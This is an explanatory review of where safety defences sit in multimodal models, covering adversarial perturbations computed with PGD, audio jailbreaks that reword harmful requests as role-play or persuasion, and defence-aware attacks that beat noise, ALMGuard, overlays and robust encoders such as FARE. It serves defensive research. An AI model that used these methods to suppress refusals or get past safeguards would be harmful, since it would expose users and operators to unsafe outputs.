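# Where to place safety defences in multimodal models: the encoder or the language model

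## How a multimodal model processes images and sound, and where it can be attacked

A multimodal language model accepts pictures, recordings or video alongside text and usually answers in text. Chat assistants use such models to describe photographs, read documents and take spoken requests. Most of these models have three parts that run in sequence. An encoder, a neural network for one kind of input, turns the image or recording into lists of numbers called features. A connector, usually a much smaller network, converts the features into a form the language model can take as input. The language model combines the converted features with the user's text prompt and writes the answer.

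Someone who controls the picture or recording can alter it so that the model describes it wrongly or answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Developers can clean the input, harden the encoder, retrain or steer the language model, or put a separate checker around the whole system. These defences stop different attacks and burden ordinary users to different degrees, and a defence in the wrong place may achieve nothing. Most experiments on where to place defences use open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with about 4 to 13 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to much larger commercial systems.

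### From pixels and sound to an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a model still used in much of the research on attacks. LLaVA uses a single matrix W to connect CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, to Vicuna, an open chat model. The encoder g turns an image X into features Z = g(X). The matrix then converts these features into H = W·Z, a set of vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors.

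Later that year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented an improved version, LLaVA-1.5, which takes a colour image of 336×336 pixels. The encoder divides the image into a 24×24 grid of patches and, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), produces 576 feature vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The connector, now a small two-layer network, converts each vector to 5,120 numbers, the width of the 13-billion-parameter language model. The language model then processes the image as 576 entries in the same sequence as the words of the question, using the same layers for both.

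A spoken request takes a similar path. Qwen2-Audio first resamples the recording to 16,000 samples per second (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*). It then computes a spectrogram, a table of the energy in 128 frequency bands with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder, originally part of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, turns the spectrogram into a shorter sequence of vectors, each covering about 40 milliseconds. Five seconds of speech become 80,000 samples, then 500 spectrogram columns, then roughly 125 vectors. In voice chat the user types nothing and the language model works from the vectors directly, so a filter for written prompts has nothing to inspect. *Voxtral* (2025) describes a model with the same layout and an explicit adapter between encoder and language model.

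One formula covers both cases. Let x be the image or recording, t the text prompt, E the encoder and C the connector. The answer y consists of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, which are words or pieces of words. Its probability is the product, over all positions i, of the probability of each token given what came before:

P(y | t, x) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, t, C(E(x)))

The language model receives the input x only as C(E(x)). An attacker who alters a picture can therefore change the answer only by changing the features, and the language model cannot check those features against the original picture.

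### Why safety training usually stops at the language model

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. According to *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025), developers usually train the model on example answers first, then adjust it according to human preferences between answers. Both steps score written answers, which the language model produces. In Qwen2-Audio's preference stage, for instance, each training item contains an input with audio, a good response and a bad one, and training raises the probability of the good response relative to the bad. Chu and colleagues state this objective in terms of the language model's parameters.

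Developers usually reuse an existing encoder, largely because this requires less training. LLaVA kept its CLIP encoder frozen throughout. The first training stage changed only the matrix W, using 595,000 pairs of images and captions. The second changed W and the language model, using 158,000 generated conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises, and none of these categories was meant to teach refusal. The largest LLaVA-1.5 model took about a day to train on one machine with eight processors. Training an encoder can take much more. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) notes that audio models typically reuse Whisper's encoder, whereas Qwen3-Omni's was trained from scratch on 20 million hours of sound. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes adding a vision encoder and later an audio encoder, at first training only a lightweight adapter to fit each one to the language model, although the full model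 was trained on visual material between these two steps.

A reused encoder keeps the weaknesses of its original training, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), so perturbations designed for ordinary image classifiers can mislead it too. Attackers can also experiment on an encoder that is public. The survey cites a 2023 study in which Dong and colleagues computed images to fool encoders they could inspect. The same images made Google's Bard chatbot give wrong descriptions, although the researchers had no access to Bard's weights.

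### Models without a clear boundary

Some models don't divide neatly into an encoder and a language model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs by where they combine the inputs. LLaVA uses late fusion. In mid-fusion, separate encoders pass features to a backbone that developers train jointly on all kinds of input. Early fusion has no separate encoders. One operator turns text, images and sound into tokens, and a single network processes them all. A developer cannot harden the encoder of an early-fusion model separately, because the model has no encoder in the ordinary sense.

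According to the same survey, dedicated vision encoders still dominate. It marks nine of the 43 models it compares as using a unified scheme of discrete tokens, in which images and sounds, like words, become entries from a fixed list. All nine also generate images or sound. Some systems, such as *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni*, mix the designs by running continuous encoders in parallel with discrete tokens. An image can then enter by two routes, and a defence on only one would leave the other open. *OmniEncoder* (2026) uses one encoder for both sight and sound and feeds its output to the language model without a connector.

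Using discrete tokens does not prevent attacks. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that searches for harmful sequences of speech tokens and then synthesises a recording from them.

### Perturbation attacks and semantic attacks

A perturbation attack makes a small, computed change to pixel values or to a waveform. The input seems much the same to a person, but the features the encoder extracts from it change a lot. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) measured this shift in LLaVA with its standard CLIP encoder. After the connector, features of attacked images had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with those of the clean originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. The paper concludes that most of the damage enters through the encoder, before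 the language model processes the input.

In a semantic attack, the readable or audible content carries the harmful request, such as an instruction written in a picture, a dangerous question read aloud, or a story that makes the question seem legitimate. Feng and colleagues played 100 harmful requests to ten open audio models. The models gave unsafe answers in 7.1% of cases when the requests were spoken plainly, and in 37.6% after a language model had rewritten them as role-play or fiction.

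Where a defence can work depends on the type of attack. A perturbation can be stopped before or in the encoder. If a filter removes the change, or if the encoder produces nearly the same features with and without it, the language model receives roughly what the clean input would have given it. A semantic attack contains no such change to remove, and an encoder is meant to pass on the words in a picture. Liu and colleagues added reading exercises to LLaVA-1.5's training so that it would handle text in images better. Stopping a semantic attack therefore means assessing the request in the text, which is a task for the language model or a separate guard.

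Real attacks often combine the two. Djanibekov and colleagues used synthetic voices to ask two speech models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, 246 harmful questions. Neither model complied with the recordings, with or without random noise. Adding a computed perturbation raised the attack success rate to 79.47% for Qwen2-Audio and 91.69% for LLaMA-Omni. The harmful question remains audible, and the perturbation only removes the refusal. Cleaning the input can therefore help, but only because the language model already refuses the clean version.

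Some attacks fit neither description well. Feng and colleagues also varied accent, emotion, age and speaking rate, which changes the waveform a great deal but leaves the request the same. They counted an attack as successful if any one of several renderings worked, and the success rate was 45.8%, the highest in their comparison.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Researchers limit a perturbation with a budget, ε, which is the largest change they allow to any one pixel value or audio sample. They usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels.

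Write δ for the perturbation and L for the loss, a number that is low when the model is likely to produce a given answer y. An attacker who simply wants a wrong answer takes y to be the correct one and solves:

maximise L(x + δ, t, y) over δ, subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every value j

An attacker who wants a particular text puts that text in place of y and minimises the loss instead. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for both. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its basic step, here for the first case:

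xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, t, y))]

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and α sets the size of the step. The projection Π then enforces the budget by resetting any value that has moved more than ε from the original image to the nearest permitted value. The attacker repeats this many times. Each gradient calculation runs backwards through the language model, the connector and the encoder, so the method needs the weights of the model or of a close substitute.

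Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other attacks that rely on gradients would not do much better than PGD. They had run PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. Their experiments used small image classifiers, so applying the conjecture to multimodal models is an extrapolation. Their framework also yields adversarial training, in which the developer adjusts the model to lower the loss that the attacker is raising.

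*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple argument for why such small changes matter. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of the weights.

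A 336×336 colour image has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values. With ε = 8/255 and, for illustration, m = 0.001, the score can move by 8/255 × 0.001 × 338,688, or about 10.6, although no pixel changes visibly. If the score were the natural logarithm of the odds between two answers, the odds would shift by a factor of about 40,000. Random noise of the same strength barely moves the score, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. With equal-sized weights, the change would typically be about 0.02.

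Deep networks are not linear, and this explanation has drawn direct criticism. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined were much less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions, which is the opposite of what the explanation assumes. The example shows how many tiny changes can add up, but it should not be taken as an account of what happens inside CLIP.

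### Where a defence can sit

The path from input to answer offers six places to intervene:

- The input. The operator blurs, compresses, denoises or adds noise to the image or recording before it reaches the encoder.
- The encoder. Developers retrain it so that perturbed and clean inputs give similar features, or replace some of its activations, the intermediate values it computes, while it runs.
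- The connector. Developers train it to give the language model usable vectors even when the features are somewhat wrong.
- The language model's weights. Further training, on perturbed inputs or on examples of refusal, changes how the model responds.
- The language model's activations. The operator replaces or shifts intermediate values during use and leaves the weights alone.
- A separate guard. Another model classifies the request or the finished answer and blocks what it rates unsafe.

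Input processing and the encoder together form the perception stage. An operator who has only downloaded the main model can change its inputs or activations, or add a ready-made guard, because none of these requires retraining the model. But changing activations requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service seldom have.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the answers, so they must use trial and error or prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. An attacker who has only the encoder falls between the two, which is common when the encoder is public. Of the 65 works for which Jain and colleagues tabulate details, 36 assume black-box access and 16 white-box. The evidence is lopsided, since 58 of these works involve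 images or video and only nine involve audio.

A defence-aware attacker also knows which defence is in use and can design the attack around it. This is often the harder test, but readers can't always tell from a study's labels whether it was run. Malik and colleagues call one of their settings black-box, although the attacker has the architecture, weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of the noise that the operator adds to each image. Such an attacker would usually be called white-box but unaware of the defence. Malik and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the noise and averages over many noisy copies of the image.

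### How researchers measure attacks and defences

| Measure | What it counts | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted output | Lower |
| Defence success rate | Share of attack attempts after which the output counts as safe | Higher |
| Benign refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the system refuses | Lower |
| Accuracy | Share of questions that the model answers correctly | Higher |
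| CIDEr | Overlap between the model's caption and captions that people wrote for the same image, with extra weight for distinctive phrases | Higher |
| Word error rate | Wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words actually spoken | Lower |
| Graded answer quality | Mark, usually out of 10, that another language model gives an answer | Higher |
| Latency | Time that the system needs to respond | Lower |

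The two success rates are not directly comparable because the papers judge attacks differently. Djanibekov and colleagues look for tell-tale phrases in the output. This method can count gibberish as safe, and it counts an attack as successful when the model complies and then refuses. Feng and colleagues use a language model as judge.

The benign refusal rate is needed because a system that refuses everything would have a perfect defence success rate. The ten audio models that Feng and colleagues tested refused 17.1% of harmless requests on average before any defence was added, so only the increase over that level is due to the defence.

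Apart from latency, the remaining measures describe clean performance on ordinary inputs and show the damage on attacked ones. Word error rate is used for transcription. Qwen2-Audio gets 1.6% on the easier test portion of LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech, and 3.6% on the harder one. The rate can exceed 100% if a transcript contains enough invented words. CIDEr, used for captioning, is not a percentage, and good models score above 100. In tests by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 with its standard encoder had a CIDEr score of 121.3 on COCO photographs, which fell to 12.9 after an attack with a budget of 4/255 and to 6.3 at 8/255.

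## Cleaning or altering the input before the encoder sees it

Some input defences try to destroy a perturbation by adding random noise, denoising the input, or running the model on several noisy copies and taking a vote. Others add a computed signal that pushes the model towards refusing harmful requests. Most of these defences alter every input, including harmless ones, because the operator doesn't know which inputs are attacks.

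### Random noise

Adding random noise to an input can disrupt the precise pattern of a perturbation while keeping the picture recognisable or the speech intelligible. SpeechGuard (Peri and colleagues, 2024) introduced this defence for speech language models by adding noise to the waveform.

Malik and colleagues added Gaussian or uniform noise to images before LLaVA's standard CLIP encoder processed them. Without the noise, their strongest attack cut the average captioning score from 100.3 to 1.1 and accuracy on questions about images from 54.6% to zero. They report that adding noise raised performance to about the level of models with robust encoders, which are trained to resist perturbations. The size of the improvement is hard to determine because the paper shows the scores with noise only as curves, and the models with robust encoders had captioning scores ranging from 7 to 44 under the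 same attack.

Adding noise takes almost no computation, and at moderate strength it left performance on clean images largely intact. Stronger noise reduces accuracy. In separate tests of common image faults, raising Gaussian noise from the mildest of five levels to the strongest cut LLaVA's captioning score by 34% and its accuracy on one set of questions by 19%. Defocus blur and JPEG compression, which an operator might also use to clean images, cut the captioning score by 27% and 11% over the same range.

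Malik and colleagues explain the benefit geometrically. Because the encoder is pretrained on a huge range of pictures, ordinary images lie in a broad region of its feature space, and moderate noise moves them only a short way within it. An attacker pushes the image's features outside that region into an unstable area, where small changes to the pixels move the features a long way.

Two measurements fit this account. Adding noise shifted the features of attacked images much further than those of clean ones. It also brought them closer to the features of the clean originals, raising the average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. Noise therefore undoes only part of the damage, but that part seems to have a large effect on the language model's output. In the team's most robust model, the similarity was about 0.95 before noise was added and hardly changed afterward.

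An attacker who expects noise can plan for it. Write η for the operator's random noise. The attacker then solves:

maximise the average of L(x + δ + η, t, y) over many draws of η, subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every value j

At each step, the attacker makes several noisy copies of the input, computes a gradient for each, and follows the mean gradient. The perturbation has to work under many noise patterns within the same budget, which rules out the finely tuned perturbations that a plain attack finds. Noise still improved performance substantially against this attacker.

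The gain did not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker. Malik and colleagues state this limit without figures or an explanation, but there are plausible reasons for it. Noise leaves the encoder's weaknesses in place, though exploiting them takes more computation. An attacker can estimate the gradient by averaging over noisy copies of the image. The estimate is rough with only a few copies, but its error shrinks with the square root of their number, so an attacker with more computing time can follow a better gradient. An attacker who can predict the noise, perhaps because the software reuses a random seed, needs no averaging, because adding a known pattern just produces another fixed image, on which ordinary PGD works.

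Denoising is a more elaborate alternative. Li, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Attack as Defense*, tested CIDER, which uses a separate denoising network and compares the image with the text prompt. CIDER lowered the success rate of attacks using computed perturbations on LLaVA-1.5 from 89.0% to 63.5%. It was also fairly demanding, with an inference time of 7.2 seconds and peak memory use of 30.2 GB, about twice what the team's own defence needed.

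### Several noisy copies and a vote

With a single noisy copy, the outcome depends partly on luck. SmoothGuard, which Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, describe for images and audio but test only on images, runs the model ten times:

1. The operator makes nine copies of the image with Gaussian noise and keeps the original as a tenth.
2. The model answers the same text prompt for each of the ten.
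3. RoBERTa, a small text model, converts each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.
4. A clustering algorithm, k-means, splits the ten vectors into two groups.
5. The operator keeps the larger group and returns the answer nearest its centre.

Keeping the original helps on ordinary inputs. Under attack, the other nine can outvote it.

Voting amplifies whichever kind of answer is already more likely. Suppose the original image always produces a harmful answer and each of nine noisy copies has a 30% chance of doing so. If the two groups separate harmful from safe answers cleanly, harmful answers win about 10% of votes and tie in another 17%. If the chance is 60%, they win about 73%, which is worse than using one noisy copy. K-means may not separate the answers cleanly, because it forms two groups even when all ten agree.

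Su and colleagues computed one adversarial image for each model and paired it with harmful prompts from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of unsafe requests. SmoothGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. The benefit varied by topic. On LLaVA-1.5, the rate fell from 58.8% to 28.9% for illegal activity but only from 54.1% to 45.9% for sexual content.

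These tests used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a subset of prompts, this noise cut attack success from 58.8% to 30.9%, and tripling the standard deviation cut it only to about 26%. Accuracy on ordinary questions began to decline beyond 0.3. The POPE benchmark tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture. With noise at 0.1, Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better on POPE than without the defence, and LLaVA did slightly worse. Scores for free-form answers barely changed.

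The main drawback is that every request takes ten runs of the full model. SmoothGuard draws on randomised smoothing, a technique that for image classifiers can come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the answer. Su and colleagues give no such proof, and they prepared their attack images in advance without taking the noise or the vote into account.

### A protective signal for speech

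In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) use PGD, the attacker's method, to compute one fixed defensive signal that the operator adds to every recording. They hypothesise that safety-trained audio models contain "safety shortcuts", input patterns that readily trigger a refusal. If so, PGD should be able to find one, just as it finds patterns that suppress refusal.

ALMGuard adds the signal to the Mel spectrogram that the encoder takes as input. (The Mel scale spaces the bands roughly as human hearing does, with finer divisions at low frequencies.) Changing the raw waveform did more harm to ordinary use. To compute the signal, Jin and colleagues took 50 spoken harmful requests and attacked them in three ways. They then solved:

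minimise the average of L(M(a) + m·δ, r) over all attacked recordings a, subject to |m·δ| ≤ 0.5

Here M(a) is the spectrogram, δ is the protective signal, and r is a standard refusal, a one-sentence apology. The mask m is 1 for the frequency bands the signal may change and 0 for the rest. One signal has to work for all the recordings, so Jin and colleagues hoped it would also work for new ones.

The mask is there to protect ordinary speech. For each band f, Jin and colleagues measured how strongly small changes affect the refusal loss, g_refuse, and how strongly they affect transcription by Whisper, g_transcribe. They ranked the bands by the ratio:

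s(f) = g_refuse(f) / (g_transcribe(f) + a small constant)

A band scores high if changing it greatly increases refusal without harming transcription much. The standard setting uses the 48 highest-scoring bands out of 128.

On Qwen2-Audio, a defensive signal across all 128 bands raised the word error rate from 6.9% to 26.9%. Adding a penalty for transcription errors to the optimisation reduced it only to 24.7%. With the 48-band mask, the word error rate was 8.7%. The mask weakened the defence only slightly, raising the average success rate of the three attacks used in training from 14.4% to 16.6%.

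The full evaluation covered six attacks on Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the four models. An asterisk marks attacks that Jin and colleagues also used to compute the signal.

| Attack | What the attacker does | No defence | Gaussian noise | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave* | Appends almost three seconds of computed sound | 53.5 | 15.0 | 4.6 |
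| AdvWave-P* | Adds a perturbation to the recording | 68.5 | 22.4 | 7.8 |
| Universal prefix | Puts the same computed sound before every request | 29.3 | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| PAIR-Audio* | Has a language model reword the request until it works | 39.1 | 35.5 | 26.3 |
| In-context attack | Shows the model examples of harmful answers | 18.3 | 21.2 | 10.9 |
| PAP-Audio | Wraps the request in persuasive arguments | 41.2 | 42.9 | 36.0 |
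| Average | | 41.6 | 25.4 | 14.6 |

The average success rate of 4.6% after defence in the paper's abstract is for AdvWave alone; the average across all six attacks is 14.6%. Results also differ widely between models. On Lyra-Base, plain noise cut AdvWave's success rate from 23.1% to 0.2%, compared with 10.6% under ALMGuard. On LLaMA-Omni, the rate was 54.8% with noise and 2.9% with ALMGuard. All of these results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

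Adding a stored signal takes almost no time, though computing it requires gradients through the whole model. Graded answer quality, out of 10, rose slightly for Lyra-Base, from 2.81 to 2.96, but fell from 6.25 to 5.69 for Qwen2-Audio. It fell from 7.26 to 6.02 for Qwen2.5-Omni because the signal had to cover all 128 bands to have much effect on reworded requests. Jin and colleagues do not report how often the models refused benign requests, which is an odd omission because the signal is meant to trigger refusals.

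Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that the defence will carry over to new attacks, but their results on the three attacks left out of training are better evidence. The argument is that, for a fixed signal and n independent examples, the expected loss on real attacks exceeds the average loss in training by at most √(ln(2/α)/2n), with probability at least 1 − α. But they fitted the signal to those same examples, so it isn't fixed in the required sense. The proof also assumes that the examples come from the same distribution as real attacks, which is no longer true once an attacker invents a new method.

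An attacker who accounts for the defence does far better. Jin and colleagues let AdvWave include each defence while it computed its sound for LLaMA-Omni. ALMGuard then reduced the attack's success by only 11.9% from the undefended 78.1%, so roughly two-thirds of attempts still worked. When the attacker ignored the defence, only 2.9% worked. Every other defence tested, including Gaussian noise, left success above 70%. Including some of them in the computation, such as smoothing the waveform, made the attack stronger than it was with no defence. Malik and colleagues had found that noise on images remained effective against an attacker who averages over it. The results may differ because AdvWave adds seconds of new sound, which gives the attacker more freedom than a small change to existing pixels.

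### A hidden warning for images

*Attack as Defense* applies a similar idea to pictures. Li and colleagues start with an image of a short written warning that the picture may contain harmful content. They compute a second image whose CLIP features match the warning's by minimising the distance ‖E(x_adv) − E(x_warning)‖ over 5,000 steps. The operator scales this second image to cover a quarter of each incoming picture, makes it partly transparent and overlays it at a random position. Computing the second image uses only the encoder, whereas ALMGuard's signal must also be optimised through the language model.

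The overlay does almost nothing by itself. On a small set of pictures containing harmful text, the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 was 75.0% without a defence and 74.4% with the overlay. A written safety prompt alone lowered it to 51.2%, and the two together lowered it to 38.7%. They may work better together because the prompt tells the model to refuse dangerous questions if the image contains an instruction phrase, and the overlay is meant to make the encoder register one. The overlay's small effect when used alone also suggests that covering part of the picture isn't enough to explain the benefit.

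The overlay adds much less protection against perturbation attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, the prompt alone cut the attacks' success rate from 89.0% to 53.5%, and the overlay lowered it by another six points. On PaliGemma, which uses a different image encoder, the prompt cut the rate from 84.3% to 37.5%, and the overlay lowered it by only one more point.

The defence takes little compute, with an inference time of about three seconds and no extra models. Its larger drawback is the loss of accuracy. LLaVA-1.5's score on ScienceQA, a set of school-level science questions, fell from 70.2% to 67.0%. On MM-Vet, which combines tasks such as reading text and doing arithmetic from pictures, its score fell from 31.1 to 23.9, a loss of almost a quarter.

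### When the content itself is the attack

Noise does little against a semantic attack. In tests by Jin and colleagues, it lowered the average success of reworded requests by less than four points, and persuasive requests succeeded slightly more often with noise than without. Noise alone could stop such a request only by making the speech unintelligible, which would make the system unusable. A protective signal can help somewhat more because it acts on the model's readiness to refuse. Even so, ALMGuard lowered the success of persuasive requests on Qwen2.5-Omni only from 77.9% to 70.3%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their signal doesn't address the meaning of a request.

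Another option is to turn the image into text before the model answers. DefenSee combines this transcription with a check on whether the image and the text prompt are consistent. Transcription converts instructions written in the image into text that the language model's safety training or a text filter can deal with. The consistency check addresses prompts that look innocent but refer to a harmful image. In principle, the same steps could also expose a perturbation, since a description that doesn't fit the rest of the request is a warning sign.

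Results for ECSO, a separate method in Li and colleagues' comparison, give some idea of what transcription can achieve. ECSO replaces the image with a description tailored to the user's question. On pictures that combined harmful scenes with harmful text, it lowered attack success from 56.7% to 21.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 50.1% to 16.8% on Qwen-VL-Chat. It was also the slowest method they timed, at 17.8 seconds, because it needs extra runs of the model.

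Transcription also has limits. A description leaves out visual detail that the user may have asked about. The model that writes it has an encoder too, so a perturbation could corrupt the description. A faithful transcript also preserves a persuasive argument or fictional framing word for word. The PAIR and PAP attacks, for example, were designed for text-only models, so transcribing them returns them to their original form.

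## Training the encoder to resist perturbations

Cleaning the input leaves the encoder as fragile as before. Developers can instead retrain the encoder on perturbed inputs until small changes to the pixels no longer shift its features much. Almost all research on this deals with images, and most of it with CLIP, because many open models use it as their encoder.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training is a min-max problem, in which a developer minimises the same quantity that an attacker maximises. Write f for the model, w for its weights and y for the correct answer to the input x. The developer solves:

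minimise over w the average, over all training examples (x, y), of [ max L(f(x + δ; w), y) over δ with |δⱼ| ≤ ε ]

The attacker tries to maximise the loss in brackets, and the developer adjusts the weights to keep even this worst-case loss low. Perturbations that worked against the old weights may fail against the new ones, so the developer has to recompute them at every training step. With ten steps of PGD, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. PGD also finds only an approximate maximum, so a model can do well in training and still fail against a stronger attack.

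TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, applied this to CLIP's image encoder. CLIP also has a text encoder, so CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its features with those of phrases such as "A photo of a cat". TeCoA perturbs pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and trains the image encoder to keep matching each one to the right phrase.

This works less well inside a multimodal model, for two reasons given in *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024). TeCoA uses only ImageNet's categories, so the features of everything else can drift. It also measures similarity by the angle between two vectors and ignores their length, so training can change that length arbitrarily. A language model, however, takes in the vectors at their actual length. With TeCoA trained at a budget of 4/255, LLaVA-1.5's captioning score on clean COCO photographs fell from 115.5 to 88.3.

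### FARE: matching the original encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues propose FARE, short for "fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings". Let E₀ be the original encoder, which stays fixed, and E the copy in training. The developer wants E to give clean images the same features as E₀ did, and wants perturbations to have little effect on those features. One loss covers both aims:

L(x) = max ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖² over δ with |δⱼ| ≤ ε

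If training lowers this loss to r² for some image, the new features of every permitted perturbed version lie within a distance r of the clean image's original features. The new features of the clean image do too, because a perturbation of zero is permitted. By the triangle inequality, no permitted perturbation can move the new features by more than 2r. The loss uses neither labels nor text, so training can use any collection of images.

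This is why a developer can swap the encoder without retraining the connector or the language model. The language model was trained on the vectors that the connector produced from E₀'s features, and those vectors change little if E produces nearly the same features. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most 2‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖ / ‖E₀(x)‖. For example, if a feature vector of length 10 moves by 0.5, the similarity changes by at most 0.1, so CLIP also keeps most of its ability to classify pictures.

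FARE training takes two passes through ImageNet, or about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Training against larger perturbations gives more protection but lowers performance on clean images. With the ordinary encoder, LLaVA-1.5 scored 115.5 on clean COCO images and 3.1 under an attack at 4/255. It scored 109.9 and 31.0 with FARE trained at 2/255, and 102.4 and 40.9 with FARE trained at 4/255.

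FARE did better against attackers who wanted one exact sentence, such as a link to a website. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six such sentences on 25 pictures each. LLaVA wrote the attacker's sentence every time with ordinary CLIP, but never with FARE trained at 4/255. These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. Attacks of 500 steps were much less successful, so a short test would have overstated the defences' strength. The protection weakens when perturbations are larger than those used in training. Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks at 8/255 largely succeeded against the FARE model.

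### Sim-CLIP

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, compare the perturbed image with the clean one inside the encoder that they are training, instead of with the original encoder's output. Let p be the features of the perturbed image and c those of the clean one. The loss is:

L = −½ [ cos(p, stop(c)) + cos(c, stop(p)) ]

Here "stop" means the training step treats the vector as a constant. Without this or a similar safeguard, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every image the same features. FARE doesn't have this problem because its target comes from a fixed encoder.

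Hossain and Imteaj argue that squared distance is a poor measure in high-dimensional spaces and that it favours pixel-level similarity over meaning. The second objection seems misplaced, since FARE compares features, not pixels. The first is weaker than it looks because, as they note, their loss is equivalent to squared distance between vectors scaled to length 1. The real difference from FARE is that Sim-CLIP ignores vector length, a property that Schlarmann and colleagues criticise in TeCoA. Its loss also has no term that ties the new encoder to the original, so only the short training and small weight updates keep the two close.

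Sim-CLIP and FARE perform similarly, and which one scores higher varies between studies. At 8/255, Hossain and Imteaj report COCO scores for LLaVA of 44.3 with Sim-CLIP and 41.6 with FARE. Malik and colleagues, who retrained both encoders for larger images and used a stronger attack, report 15.0 for Sim-CLIP and 17.9 for FARE.

### How far short fine-tuning can go

Malik and colleagues put several robust encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and attacked 500 images from each of six datasets. Their strongest attack uses several correct captions or answers per image. It first runs a version that needs less compute, sets aside the images on which the model fails, and attacks the rest at higher numerical precision. The table shows average scores on clean images and under this attack at 8/255.

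| Encoder | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the ordinary CLIP encoder, but its developers used adversarial training from the start, on a web-scale collection of images with text. AdvXL-G is a larger encoder that had similar pretraining, followed by further adversarial training on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is a smaller image classifier that was trained only on ImageNet. Even with the best of these encoders, performance is much worse on attacked images than on clean ones.

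Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's limited robustness to its closeness to CLIP's original features. In an earlier paper, *Robust-LLaVA*, an overlapping team (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) made the related point that FARE trains for only two passes to preserve CLIP's general abilities, which leaves little room to learn robust features. AdPO, which trains the encoder by preference optimisation, scored higher than FARE but was similarly limited under the strongest attack.

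In the 2026 paper's appendix, fine-tuning the whole language model together with FARE raised the clean COCO caption score from 108.7 to 117.3 but barely changed the score under the strongest attack, which went from 17.9 to 18.0. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that FARE suffers because the language model never adapts to the new encoder.

This comparison doesn't show that staying close to CLIP's original features caused the difference. ViT-B/16 was not constrained to stay close to them and did worse than FARE, so removing the constraint is not enough. Training data also matters. Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-H, a larger version of AdvXLCLIP-L, scored 57.2 on COCO, while AdvXL-H, its counterpart with the extra ImageNet training, scored 43.9. FARE also trains on ImageNet, which may explain part of its weakness. A fairer test would be to train an encoder on web-scale data while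 keeping it close to CLIP's original features. The evidence for large-scale adversarial training on images with text is stronger than the evidence for dropping the original features.

Developers can't simply swap such an encoder in for CLIP. Its features differ from CLIP's, so they have to train the connector and the language model to use it. That is quick for LLaVA-1.5 but could be expensive for a much larger model. Developers can first run a test from Malik and colleagues that needs little compute. The researchers fit a single linear map from the robust encoder's features to CLIP's, then attack the result as an image classifier at 1/255. In *Robust-LLaVA*, the large encoders kept most of their robustness after this mapping, while the smaller ones trained only on ImageNet fell below 60% accuracy on every dataset.

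### What ordinary users lose

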